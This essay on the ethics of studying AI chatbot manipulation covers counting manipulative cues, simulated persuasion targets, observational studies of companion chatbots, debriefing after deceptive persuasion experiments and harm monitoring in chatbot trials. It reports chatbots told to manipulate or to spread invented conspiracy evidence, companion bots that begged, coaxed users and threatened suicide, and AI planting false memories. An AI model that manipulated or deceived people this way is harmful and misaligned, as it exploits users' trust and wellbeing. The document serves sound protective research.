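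Across policy, finance and health, the two versions of the chatbot differed on 3 of 12 outcomes, and the one with manipulative instructions had the larger effect each time. The researchers counted cues only in the policy experiments, so nobody knows whether extra cues explain those three differences.

The policy result doesn't prove that the extra manipulation was harmless. The manipulative chatbot's three-point lead in getting people to switch sides wasn't statistically significant, but with samples of this size, the true advantage could be nearly ten points. Different manipulative cues may also have opposite effects. Maligning a group or casting doubt on people and institutions around the participant was associated with more belief change, while appeals to guilt and fear were not. A chatbot may appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting, so these correlations don't show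 that guilt backfires.

Counting the cues is difficult. The language model that counted them matched human labels on 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a harder set. Experts and laypeople also disagreed. On a small sample of the hard cases, their agreement was about −0.05, and the experts' agreement with the model was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

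Counting a chatbot's attempts to manipulate people is a poor way to measure outcome harm but a much better way to measure process harm, which lies in the attempt. A company that wants its chatbot to manipulate people less because manipulation wrongs them can therefore measure its progress without recruiting anyone.

### How a simulated user works

Akbulut and colleagues also had a language model play the participants. They varied whether it knew much or little about the topic and whether it was told to resist the chatbot's suggestions or accept them readily. In these synthetic dialogues, cues appeared in 64.5% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and 22.3% of replies from the one given only a covert goal. Both rates were more than twice as high as with real people.

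The ratio between the two chatbots was about three to one in both settings. The simulation would therefore have been enough to compare the two instructions, but it would have greatly overstated how much manipulation real users face. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. They add that it may also have arisen partly because they could give the chatbot more adversarial instructions with simulated users than would be acceptable with people.

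In those dialogues the simulated user only had to keep the conversation going. To measure whether persuasion succeeds, it also has to change its mind the way a person would. Moore and colleagues built a simulated target for this purpose, which works as follows:

1. **Map the beliefs.** For each of 27 debate topics, the researchers draw up a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with probabilities that specify how each bears on the others. For "Social media are making people stupid", one related belief might be that short videos reduce people's attention span.
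2. **Set the starting point.** The target begins with low, medium or high belief in the main claim, plus some random variation. It also gets a personality that responds to logic, emotion or authority.
3. **Split up the message.** A language model breaks each of the persuader's messages into separate claims. It scores which beliefs a claim bears on, in which direction, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
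4. **Update the beliefs.** The program treats each claim as evidence and moves the relevant probabilities. Claims count for more if they are relevant and suit the target's personality.
5. **Write the reply.** A language model answers in the target's name, using the new beliefs and the conversation so far.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the fourth step. Suppose the target thinks it 30% likely that short videos reduce attention span. If they do, it thinks it 70% likely that social media are making people stupid, and if they don't, 20%. Its belief in the main claim is then

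0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.35

The chatbot now cites a finding that would be twice as likely if short videos really did reduce attention span. Bayes' rule doubles the odds of that belief from 3:7 to 6:7, which makes it 46% likely. The belief in the main claim rises to

0.46 × 0.70 + 0.54 × 0.20 = 0.43

A target that responds only to emotion would give the finding less weight and move less.

### Checking the simulation against people

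Moore and colleagues compared this target with two simpler ones. One was an ordinary language model told to play a person. The other was a language model given the belief network but no rule for updating it.

GPT-5.4 first read 50 conversations from each source and scored how human the target seemed. Real people scored 80.0 out of 100, the network target 81.3, and the simpler targets about 64. This is encouraging, but the judge was another language model, and a target can seem human without changing its mind as people do.

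The replay test is more direct. The researchers asked 76 people about one topic and its related beliefs before and after a conversation, then ran the simulators from similar starting beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network target and about 0.145 for each simpler target. Predicting from other people with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151. These differences are tiny and come from a single topic, and the researchers call the result a pilot.

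Two further tests checked for obvious faults. A good target shouldn't be much easier to move in one direction than the other, yet the model that could see the network went from 0.01 to 0.93 when a chatbot argued that felons should regain the vote, and stayed at 0.99 when the chatbot argued against it. A good target also shouldn't be swayed by a chatbot that just repeats "This proposition is true", but both simpler targets moved more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. The network target did better on both tests, but neither included human participants, so they can't show how closely it matches people.

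These faults can change which chatbot looks dangerous. The researchers ranked five leading models and the empty repeater by how far they moved each target. The repeater came first with one of the simpler targets, second with the other and last with the network target. A company that relied on the wrong simulator could release its most persuasive model believing it was among the safest.

Even the best simulator doesn't remove the need for human participants. Moore and colleagues analysed 255 conversations with real people in the same project, and checking a simulator for a new kind of influence would require new data. Nobody can ethically collect those data on the most dangerous topics. The network also leaves out trust built over time and threats to a person's identity, so it would be a poor stand-in for someone attached to a companion chatbot.

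### Asking other people to judge the replies

OpenAI's test uses copies of posts from r/changemyview, so it draws on real people's opinions without trying to change them. The subreddit's moderators contrasted it with the Zurich experiment. Kowal and colleagues group it with tests in which one group of people supplies the prompts and another judges how persuasive the replies are.

Ratings of this kind can show whether one model writes more convincing arguments than another, or than the forum's human members, but not whether the person who wrote the post would have changed her mind. She might know a fact that defeats the argument, or have a private worry that makes it persuasive to her. Kowal and colleagues note that the method doesn't capture the effect of tailoring a message to its reader. Raters are also looking out for persuasion, so they may mark down flattery that would have worked on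 its target.

Companies can save money by using a language model to rate persuasiveness, but Kowal and colleagues report that such models have had limited success matching human judgments.

A rater who spends a day reading arguments for violence may still need breaks and the right to skip items. Researchers owe the forum's members less protection because nobody is trying to influence them. But they wrote for each other, so researchers should remove usernames, and there is no reason to build profiles of the members.

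### People who are already exposed

Some harms develop too slowly for an experiment or are too serious to cause on purpose. Researchers can instead study people who encountered the influence in their own lives. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.ai users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. It asked how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them.

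People who used the chatbots heavily at the start tended to keep doing so, and those still heavily engaged a year later reported lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link between continued heavy use and lower well-being. Heavy use at the start had no direct link with later well-being once the researchers controlled for continued use.

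The effects were small. People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive at the start scored about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through their continued use. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. For example, someone may have lost touch with friends that year and then turned to a chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original group didn't return, and they may have fared better or worse than the rest.

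Even so, the survey covers a year of ordinary use, while the longest experiments with companion chatbots have lasted weeks. It also included 108 people who had stopped using Character.ai.

Observation can also reveal behaviour that no ethics board would let researchers build into a chatbot. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, researchers interviewed 16 people about their romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats in a diary. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care, begged for love and started unwanted sexual exchanges. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship.

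The chat excerpts record what the companions wrote, so the evidence doesn't rest on memory alone. The study can't show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers recruited through online communities and wrote directly to people who had posted about their companions. But one authentic suicide threat is enough reason for a company or regulator to look for more.

Researchers who observe harm they didn't cause still have duties to the people they study. Private chats are among the most sensitive data a person can share. Participants in the diary study could choose which of 13 prompts to answer and which screenshots to include, and they could do the interview without keeping a diary. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's models to sort people's descriptions of their relationships with chatbots. Researchers who collect such descriptions should tell people beforehand if the text will go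 to another AI company.

As in experiments, payment mustn't depend on continued use of the chatbot. Researchers also need a plan for what they may find. If a participant shares a chat in which her AI companion threatens to kill itself, the researcher may be the only other person who has seen it. The researcher should at least explain that software produced the threat and that other users have had similar experiences, and tell the participant where to find support. The participant should decide whether to end the relationship.

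### Deciding whether anyone needs to be exposed

Researchers and ethics boards could work through these questions in order and stop once one of the methods gives an adequate answer.

1. **Would the decision be the same whatever effect the chatbot has on people?** If a developer would remove the behaviour anyway, a test of whether the model attempts it is enough.
2. **Do existing data answer the question?** Moore and colleagues had annotated conversations with only 32 people when they looked at which styles of argument worked, so they also analysed 750 conversations from an earlier experiment. In both sets, appeals to authority went with less persuasion.
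3. **Is the aim to compare models or instructions?** Simulated users and outside raters may be enough if the comparison comes out the same with several different simulators. If it doesn't, the result depends on the simulator and the question is still open.
4. **Are people already exposed?** Surveys and donated chats can show what products do and how users fare over months or years. They rarely establish cause, although researchers can learn more when a company changes its product for some users before others.
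5. **Does the answer depend on how people respond?** Researchers need human participants to measure how far a chatbot changes beliefs or decisions, to test whether a warning helps, and to check a simulator. They can use simulations first to discard weak designs, so that fewer people face the manipulation.
6. **Would the study have to cause serious harm to be informative?** Then nobody should run it. Developers and regulators have to act on attempt tests, observation and milder experiments, and accept that they won't know the exact size of the danger.

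Suppose a company wants to know whether its companion chatbot puts pressure on people who try to leave. It can have simulated users say goodbye a thousand times and count the replies that contain begging, threats or appeals to guilt. If it finds any, it can remove them without first measuring how many customers they would keep from leaving.

The company might then want to know whether a short reminder to take a break makes it easier for people to stop. The company can only test this on real users, but it can ask existing users to join a study and randomly give half of them the reminder. Nobody in the study would face more manipulation than before, because the company would randomise only who gets the reminder.

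## Debriefing: whether it undoes what the experiment did

Screening, low stakes and short chats reduce the influence on participants, but a study of persuasion still has to persuade some of them. Researchers rely on the debriefing to undo the remaining influence. The debriefing has three separate purposes: to tell participants the truth about the study, to reverse its effect on them, and to offer to delete their data now that they know what they took part in.

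A debriefing can inform participants that they were deceived without reversing the deception's effect. A participant may understand that a chatbot lied to her about vaccines and still feel more nervous about them than she did before the experiment. An ethics board can check the wording and the offer to delete data by reading the debriefing page. To find out whether the debriefing reversed the effect, researchers have to measure participants' beliefs again, and many don't.

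Debriefings are often worded too vaguely. *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) cites evidence that a general admission of deception usually isn't enough, and that researchers have to refute the particular falsehood. It also cites a review in which fewer than a quarter of misinformation papers from the previous six years reported this kind of debriefing.

### The conspiracy experiments

Costello and colleagues measured beliefs again after their correction. They recruited 3,996 American adults for four experiments. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. A language model condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, which excluded firm believers and sceptics.

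Software then randomly assigned her to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Right after the chat, she rated the same sentence again. The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

| Study | People | Chatbot | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,092 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | 814 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
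| 3 | 818 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | 1,272, including the GPT-5.2 group | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 | +16 to +23 | −17 to −25 |

GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last study, lowered belief by 14 points even when the researchers told it to promote the theory.

Participants whose chatbot had been instructed to promote a theory then went through a two-stage correction. First, they read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they had probably seen false claims. Then they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which was given the whole transcript, including the first chatbot's hidden instructions, and told to identify and rebut each false claim. Finally, participants rated the theory a third time.

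In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 below. (The changes don't add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the first one for people's starting beliefs.) One participant in Study 2 began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

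In Study 4, people who had heard arguments against their theory also got the corrective conversation, and they didn't move back towards believing it. This makes it less likely that participants were discounting everything the first chatbot had told them.

### What the third rating leaves open

Participants gave the third rating minutes after the correction. Psychologists have described a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a claim after they have forgotten the warning that came with it. If that happened here, belief could have risen again within weeks without anyone noticing.

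The new beliefs were also only minutes old when the correction began, which may have made them easier to remove. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold*, a related study of AI debunking, suggests that people may give up theories about recent events more easily because they don't yet hold them firmly. The same reasoning would favour debriefing people immediately, as Costello and colleagues did, rather than by email weeks later.

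It is unclear which part of the correction worked. Participants rated the theory only after both the written notice and the second chat, so the notice may have produced most of the effect. Some people may also have lowered their ratings because they could see that the researchers wanted them to. Costello and colleagues argue that such compliance isn't a serious problem in online experiments, but it seems likely when people give a rating just after confirming in writing that they saw false claims.

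The first chat also changed more than the belief under discussion. In an exploratory analysis of Study 1, chatbots that promoted one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others they hadn't mentioned. Participants' trust in AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale after a chatbot misled them, slightly more than after one argued against the theory. The researchers measured both effects before the correction but not after it, so a participant could have stopped believing in chemtrails but remained more willing to believe other conspiracy theories.

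Some evidence suggests that a correction can also affect other beliefs. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), researchers had an AI argue against conspiracy theories about the assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. A month after the killing, they asked participants about a later shooting at a church and found suggestive evidence that the earlier debunking had made them less receptive to new conspiracy theories. However, these participants had not first heard an AI argue for a conspiracy, so the result may not carry over to a corrective debriefing.

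Some people can also stay misled even when the average belief falls below its starting point. In Study 1, the average would still have been 5.8 points below the start if one participant in ten had remained 20 points above their starting belief and the others had ended about 9 points below theirs. This matters most for the 7% of participants whose belief had risen by at least 40 points in the first chat. Researchers could easily address this by reporting how many people remained, say, ten points or more above their first rating.

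Leaving people with less belief in a theory than they had before the experiment isn't necessarily a good result either. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so most people whose belief ended lower were probably closer to the truth. But some participants had chosen the theory that COVID came from a laboratory, which remains disputed. If a correction leaves them believing it less than they did at the start, the researchers have again moved their beliefs in a direction the researchers chose.

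### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Psychologists have known for half a century that explaining a deception may not undo its effects. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then told them they had done well or badly. Even after the researchers explained that this feedback was false and had nothing to do with their answers, people who had heard they did well still rated their ability higher than people who had heard they did badly. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how such impressions can outlast the evidence for them, generally removed people's false beliefs about themselves.

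A likely reason is that people think of their own explanations for why the false information is true. Someone who hears that she is good at spotting fake notes may recall how well she understands her friends, and that memory still seems relevant after she learns the score was invented. A persuasive chatbot encourages the same process, because the participant contributes her own arguments. During the first chat, the chemtrails participant went from tentative concern to calling for people to stand up to those in power. A correction that rebuts only the chatbot's claims may leave the participant's own reasoning unchanged.

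Studies of fake news are more encouraging, with exceptions. In 2020, Greene and Murphy showed readers of an Irish news website true and invented stories about COVID. Each reader saw two of four invented stories. Afterwards, the researchers showed each reader those two stories again, said they had made them up, and gave accurate information on each topic.

A week later, people rated the invented stories they had seen before at 19 out of 100 for truthfulness, compared with 22 for invented stories that were new to them. The stories they had seen also no longer affected their plans, except that people who had read that coffee protects against COVID now intended to drink slightly less coffee than others did. The researchers found no sleeper effect. An earlier study followed people for six months and found that debriefed participants were less likely than newcomers to misremember a fake story as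 real.

Debriefing was much less effective for one invented story, which claimed that the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a firm notorious for misusing Facebook data. Even after a second debriefing at the end of the follow-up, about 22% of people still believed it, compared with 5% to 7% for the other three stories. This may be partly because the correction called the story untrue but then said that there was "no known association" between the app and the firm, so a suspicious reader could still think that one might be found.

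These results come from people who chose to return. Of the 4,228 who completed the first part, 1,547 were included in the follow-up analysis, and those who distrusted the researchers after the debriefing may have been less likely to give an email address. The study also had no comparison group that saw the fake stories without a correction, because the researchers didn't want anyone to leave misinformed during a pandemic. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the passing of time.

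### When the false belief becomes a memory

Researchers can also give people memories of things that never happened. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) tested debriefing after trying to plant such a memory in 123 people. They asked participants about childhood events that a relative, usually the mother, had described, and added an invented one in which the participant got lost at age five while shopping with family. By the end of two interviews, 14% said they remembered the invented event and another 52% believed it had happened.

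The interviewers then told participants that one event was false and let them guess which. They explained that the research team, not the relative, had made it up, and described the purpose of the study, speaking slowly and sympathetically. Right afterwards, 7% still believed the event had happened and 11% still said they remembered it. Three days later, 8% of the 101 people who replied believed it had happened and 6% said they remembered it.

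Participants' belief in the false event fell as soon as they were debriefed, but their memory of it took longer to fade. Most of those who still remembered the event no longer believed it had happened, much as an adult may remember seeing Santa Claus without believing in him. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, a small study with doctored videos, likewise found that debriefing appeared to undo false beliefs but had less effect on memories. A false memory that someone no longer believes is a much smaller ethical problem than one they still believe, because belief influences what people do more than memory does.

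The three-day follow-up also helps in judging the immediate ratings. About 17% of participants said they had definitely or probably gone along with the interviewer when discussing the false event. People who say what an interviewer wants to hear before a debriefing may do so afterwards too, so Greene and colleagues had a senior researcher who hadn't interviewed anyone send the follow-up survey.

More intensive suggestion may leave more false beliefs and memories after debriefing. Greene and colleagues describe an experiment in which Oeberst and her team interviewed people three times and strongly encouraged them to imagine false childhood events. About 60% of participants still accepted the events right after a procedure meant to reverse the memories, and about a quarter still accepted or remembered them a year later. Some of those events, such as getting lost, may really have happened without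 the parents remembering.

A chatbot can plant false memories as well. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had people watch a video of a robbery and then had some of them answer misleading questions. People interviewed by a generative chatbot formed about three times as many false memories as those who got no misleading questions, and the number hadn't fallen a week later. Similar experiments are needed to test whether a debriefing removes these memories.

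### DeepMind's compulsory quiz

Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants at the end of their nine experiments on policy, finance and health, using a video, a written explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz. Participants in the finance experiments then learned that nobody had invested their bonus and that the replay of past market data had never happened.

The quiz is better than a page that people can skip, because it shows whether they took in the facts. But it tests only the first task of a debriefing. A participant can correctly answer that the fund was fictional and still think risky funds are the best place for her savings. In the policy experiments, the civic groups were invented but the issues were real, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. Learning that the group doesn't exist gives a participant no reason to reconsider an opinion she formed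 from one-sided arguments. The debriefing could also have given her the best arguments for the other side and asked for her opinion again.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the second task. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering them towards risky financial decisions. About half used an interface that flagged the manipulation as it happened, which reduced the shift in their beliefs by 78%. The others got no such help until the debriefing.

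The researchers split the debriefing in two. They first told participants that the chatbot had been manipulative and what its goal was. Participants then rated its advice again for accuracy, balance, bias and helpfulness, and said whether they still planned to act on it. They also repeated the questions about AI assistants in general that they had answered at the start. The researchers gave them the full explanation of the study only after they had answered all these questions.

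The question about acting on the advice is especially valuable because outcome harm depends on what people do next. But Smith and colleagues didn't ask participants to rate the target belief again after the reveal. Costello and colleagues did, but didn't measure trust in AI again. Asking both sets of questions would add perhaps two minutes to a study.

### Participants who leave early

A debriefing at the end of a session doesn't reach people who leave early. Costello and colleagues report that every participant in the misleading conditions completed the correction before leaving, but they also mention people who dropped out after being assigned to a condition. Someone who closed the browser during the first chat would have missed the correction. That person might have left because the chatbot upset them, and would then have needed the debriefing more than most.

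Wu showed participants the written debriefing before the code they needed to claim their payment, so anyone who wanted the money had to reach that page. This works only if people who stop early can reach it too. A visible "Leave" button should take them straight to the debriefing and then to the code. Any message to people who close the window should put the true information in its first sentence, because many won't open a link.

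Researchers should also report how many people they exposed but never debriefed. If 20 of 1,000 participants leave after the first few persuasive messages and ignore the follow-up message, the study has probably left some of them with a false belief, however well the debriefing worked for the other 980.

### Learning that one was fooled

Greene and colleagues point out that participants may feel foolish or betrayed when a debriefing reveals a deception, and may trust science less afterwards. They also cite several studies in which people said they enjoyed deceptive research and understood why it was necessary, but those studies mostly involved fairly harmless deceptions. Someone who learns that a chatbot picked up on her loneliness and used it has more reason to be upset than someone who was led to misremember a shopping trip.

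Researchers can help participants by telling them truthfully how common their reaction was. In the shopping-centre study, about two thirds of people remembered or believed the false event, so an interviewer could honestly tell a participant that most people did. Researchers shouldn't make the manipulation sound milder than it was, because that would deceive participants again, and people who don't know what happened to them can't correct for it.

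A participant may still not want every detail at once. When Smith and colleagues tested an early version of their interface on 12 people, a panel listing every tactic overwhelmed the users, who found a short summary at the end easier to follow. A debriefing could begin with a few plain sentences about the chatbot's goal and its main false claims, then let the participant open her own transcript with the manipulative passages marked. She should also be able to contact a person, particularly if the chat was about her own life. Participants who have grown attached to a chatbot over several weeks need more than this.

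Marking those passages is hard. Two of the researchers labelled the manipulative tactics in 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. The researchers therefore had the chatbot record, before each reply, the tactic it planned to use. Any team that builds its own manipulative chatbot can do the same and use the record in the debriefing.

### One AI correcting another

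In Study 2 of the conspiracy experiments, the same model was used both to lie to participants and to correct the lies afterward. It is odd to tell people that an AI has just lied to them and then ask them to believe another AI. The practical case for using a chatbot to make the corrections is still strong, because it can answer every false claim in thousands of different conversations, while a human team would need weeks to write that many corrections.

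Using a second chatbot to correct participants' beliefs probably works best on the people who were easiest to mislead. Costello and colleagues found that participants who trusted AI more changed their beliefs further in whichever direction the chatbot argued. That is convenient, but the correction may rely on the same deference that caused the problem. It may also fail if a participant stops trusting AI after reading the written notice and ignores the second chatbot, but keeps a belief she now regards as her own.

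The second chatbot can also make mistakes. In Study 3, fact-checking software rated about 4% of GPT-4o's claims as false when it argued against a theory, even though it had been instructed to be accurate. At roughly 12 checkable claims per conversation, that is about one false claim in every two conversations. If the corrective chats were similar, many participants were given a new false claim while the old ones were being corrected.

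Rebutting false claims also leaves misleading true ones unanswered. Most of what GPT-4o said in favour of the theories was accurate, and its most accurate conversations still raised belief by about 11 points in the first two studies. A chatbot told to find false statements could overlook a true fact that the first chatbot had used to suggest something untrue.

Researchers can reduce these problems by writing the main correction themselves, with links to sources participants can check, and using an AI only to address the details of each participant's own conversation. They should read a sample of those corrective chats. They could also randomly give some participants only the human-written page and others both the page and the chat. If the page alone worked as well, the second chatbot would be unnecessary.

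### Withdrawing data

When researchers conceal a study's purpose, participants can initially consent only to what they know. Asking for their consent again after the debriefing lets them decide knowing the purpose. Wu gave 50 people this chance to withdraw, and nobody did. Greene and colleagues gave 123 people the same chance in the interview and again in the follow-up survey, and nobody withdrew either time.

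This suggests that few people mind such studies enough to withdraw, but it is weaker evidence of approval than it appears. With no withdrawals among 123 people, the true rate could still be about 2%. Participants may find it awkward to refuse an interviewer who has just been kind, and most people who finish a task online just want their payment code. The question about withdrawing should therefore offer two equally prominent answers, and payment shouldn't depend on which one the participant picks.

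Deleting the data protects her privacy and respects her decision, but it doesn't change what she believes. She should get the correction whether or not she lets the researchers keep her data. She may be happy for researchers to analyse her answers but not for strangers to read her chat. Costello and colleagues put the conversations from their study on a public website, which lets other researchers check the work. Teams that plan to do this should ask about publication separately, and tell participants the date after which a transcript can no longer be removed.

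Withdrawals can bias a study if the people who felt most manipulated are the ones who leave. Researchers have to accept that risk and report how many people withdrew. Keeping a participant's data against her wishes because it is especially informative would defeat the purpose of asking for her consent.

### A protocol with a delayed check

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can convince people that gold has outperformed the American stock market over the last century, a false claim used in an earlier quiz experiment. The chatbot would try to persuade 300 people, while another 300 would chat about something neutral. A participant who kept believing the claim might move her savings into gold, so the debriefing has to correct the belief.

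1. Before recruiting, the researchers write a one-page correction with the true figures and links to sources. On the consent form, they ask permission to contact participants after a week and after a month, and offer separate payment for each reply.
2. During the chat, the software records the chatbot's planned tactic and every claim about gold or shares.
3. When the participant finishes or clicks "Leave", she reads that the chatbot had instructions to mislead her. The page gives the true figures next to the chatbot's false claims. Anyone who closes the window gets the correction as a message the same day.
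4. The page explains that a belief can outlast the evidence for it. It asks the participant which reasons she found convincing, including any of her own, and answers the most common ones.
5. She rates the claim about gold again, along with a related claim, her plans for her savings, her trust in AI and how she feels about the study. Then she decides what the researchers may do with her data.
6. A week later, a researcher who had no contact with her sends a short survey in which the question about gold appears among several others. It doesn't mention the debriefing until she has answered. The survey ends with the correction, and the researchers repeat it after a month.

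The people who had the neutral chat answer the same surveys, because opinions about gold also change with the news. If, after a week, 12% of the exposed group and 8% of the neutral group give ratings at least ten points above their first, the chatbot is probably still misleading about 4% of the people it talked to, or 12 out of 300. The researchers can't tell which 12, so they should offer further help to everyone in the exposed group whose rating is still high.

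Some participants won't reply to a follow-up. Even among those who gave Greene and Murphy an email address, about a quarter didn't complete the follow-up. Researchers shouldn't assume that people who don't reply have recovered. They can calculate the result twice, once as if all of these people had recovered and once as if none had, and report both figures.

The researchers also shouldn't expose all 300 people before they have the results of the first check. They could begin with 60 and wait a week. If the exposed group still believes the claim more than the neutral group does, they should correct those 60 people again, by phone if necessary, and expose nobody else until they have a correction that lasts.

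## Watching for harm during longer chatbot trials

In a month-long trial, a participant can get worse in the first week, well before the debriefing at the end. Researchers therefore need to check for harm while people are still using the chatbot. Medical researchers developed a method for doing this in drug trials. Most of it also applies to chatbot trials, though few chatbot researchers have used all of it.

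### How monitoring works

An adverse event is any unwanted change in a participant's health or circumstances during a study, whether or not the study caused it. The definition is this broad because the cause is usually unclear at first. Researchers who recorded only the events they blamed on the chatbot could easily miss an effect they hadn't expected.

Suppose a woman joins a four-week trial of a companion chatbot. In the second week she skips choir practice and tells the chatbot she would rather spend the evening with it. The researchers should have decided before recruiting anyone whether giving up a regular social activity counts as an adverse event. If they decide afterwards, they may be tempted to choose a definition that makes the trial look safe.

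Researchers running a long trial need more than one way to find out whether the chatbot is harming participants. A weekly questionnaire could ask how often participants saw friends, but it may come six days after a problem appears. Software could flag worrying messages, but it covers only what participants type. Staff could also phone participants and hear about changes in their social lives.

A reviewer then has to grade the adverse event. It is serious if it involves, for example, death, danger to life or hospital admission. A hospital admission after an overdose counts even if the participant goes home the next day, but missing choir practice doesn't. The reviewer also records whether the event was a known risk and how likely it is that the study caused it. In a drug trial, the judgment about cause rests largely on timing and the patient's other illnesses. Chatbot researchers can also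 read the transcript. If a participant stopped going to choir after the chatbot told her that her friends there didn't understand her, the chatbot probably contributed, though it may not have if she had been planning to leave for months.

For this participant, a phone call and an offer to end the chats early would probably be enough. If someone describes a plan to kill themselves, a clinician has to reach them quickly, so the team needs each participant's phone number and location before the trial starts. The team also has to decide what the chatbot does in the meantime. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes one chatbot that blocks further use and refers the person to crisis services, and another that bypasses ChatGPT and sends scripted messages about crisis lines. Blocking seems riskier, because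 it cuts the person off from something they had turned to for help.

Researchers should promptly report serious unexpected events to the ethics board. After the trial, they should publish the number of events in each group, including minor ones.

### Safety boards and stopping rules

An ethics board approves the plan before a trial begins, but it usually doesn't follow the results as they come in. In larger medical trials, an independent safety board does that. Its members are typically a few clinicians and a statistician with no stake in the outcome. They meet at set points, compare the groups, and recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

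An independent monitoring board can look at results that the researchers shouldn't see. If the people running a trial knew that one group was doing worse, they might treat that group differently and spoil the comparison. Independence also matters because researchers who have spent two years building a chatbot may be slow to conclude that it is hurting people. A small pilot doesn't need a board, but it could have one outside clinician with the authority to pause the trial.

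With a stopping rule, the board knows in advance how much harm is too much. Suppose that about 4% of people would become markedly more withdrawn over a month even without the chatbot. The rule could be to pause the trial if this happens to nine or more of the first 100 people who use it. If the chatbot has no effect, the rule will pause the trial by mistake about 2% of the time. If the chatbot triples the rate to 12%, the rule will pause the trial about 86% of the time. These figures are for a single check of the data, and further checks would add false alarms.

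Rare but serious events need a stricter rule. Researchers should pause recruitment after even one suicide attempt until the board has read the transcript. They also need a plan for people already in the trial, since suddenly switching off a companion chatbot can itself cause distress.

### How often researchers do this

*Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 23 completed trials from an international registry. Seven never mentioned adverse events. Only nine defined them, and the definitions varied from a symptom checklist to getting worse on the trial's main measure. In their main results papers, six trials reported at least one event, seven reported none, and two listed adverse events as "not applicable".

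More of these trials probably had adverse events than reported them, because all of them treated people with mental health disorders. Some participants in trials that reported none had dropped out because of adverse events, including serious ones. Researchers should therefore ask everyone who leaves why they are leaving. Six of the seven trials in which staff worked with participants in person mentioned adverse events, compared with five of the eleven with only remote support. Most chatbot trials have no in-person staff.

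Gómez Bergin and colleagues also cite a 2014 review that found only one mental health trial that had stopped because of unacceptable adverse events. The treatments may have been safe, but if a trial doesn't count adverse events, its researchers can't tell when there have been enough to stop it.

Trials of generative chatbots have been no better at monitoring harm. Of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, two formally monitored adverse events, and none defined them. One of the two tested a version of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, and recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, such as a message that seemed to approve of being hungover. The other tested Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College, and recorded events that included inappropriate medical advice.

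Most of these are mistakes by the chatbot, which are different from adverse events, meaning harm that has already happened to a participant. A chatbot can give bad medical advice that the participant ignores, or say nothing wrong to someone whose depression gets worse anyway. Researchers need to count mistakes as well as adverse events, because mistakes can be early signs of harm.

The reviews may exaggerate the neglect somewhat. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) lists safety as "not reported" for 13 of 14 studies. One of the 13 tested Limbic Care, a chatbot for patients of England's National Health Service. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, clinicians supervised its use and constantly monitored the conversations for harmful replies. All three reviews cover digital tools meant to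 treat mental health problems, where researchers at least have medical guidelines to follow. Researchers who study persuasion or companionship usually come from other fields and may never have had to report an adverse event.

### Three small trials

Staff in the Therabot trial read every message. According to CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, the team recruited 210 adults through a national advertising campaign on Meta's platforms. The participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that 106 of them used Therabot. Those 106 sent an average of 260 messages each over the trial, or roughly 27,500 in all.

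MedPath reported that Nicholas Jacobson, who led the research, personally monitored all the messages. Staff contacted participants 13 times to correct something Therabot had said. They also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as when participants expressed suicidal thoughts. The researchers had screened people for such thoughts at entry, but in this trial screening didn't remove the need for monitoring. Reading every message can shorten the time before someone corrects a bad reply, though it doesn't stop the reply from reaching the participant.

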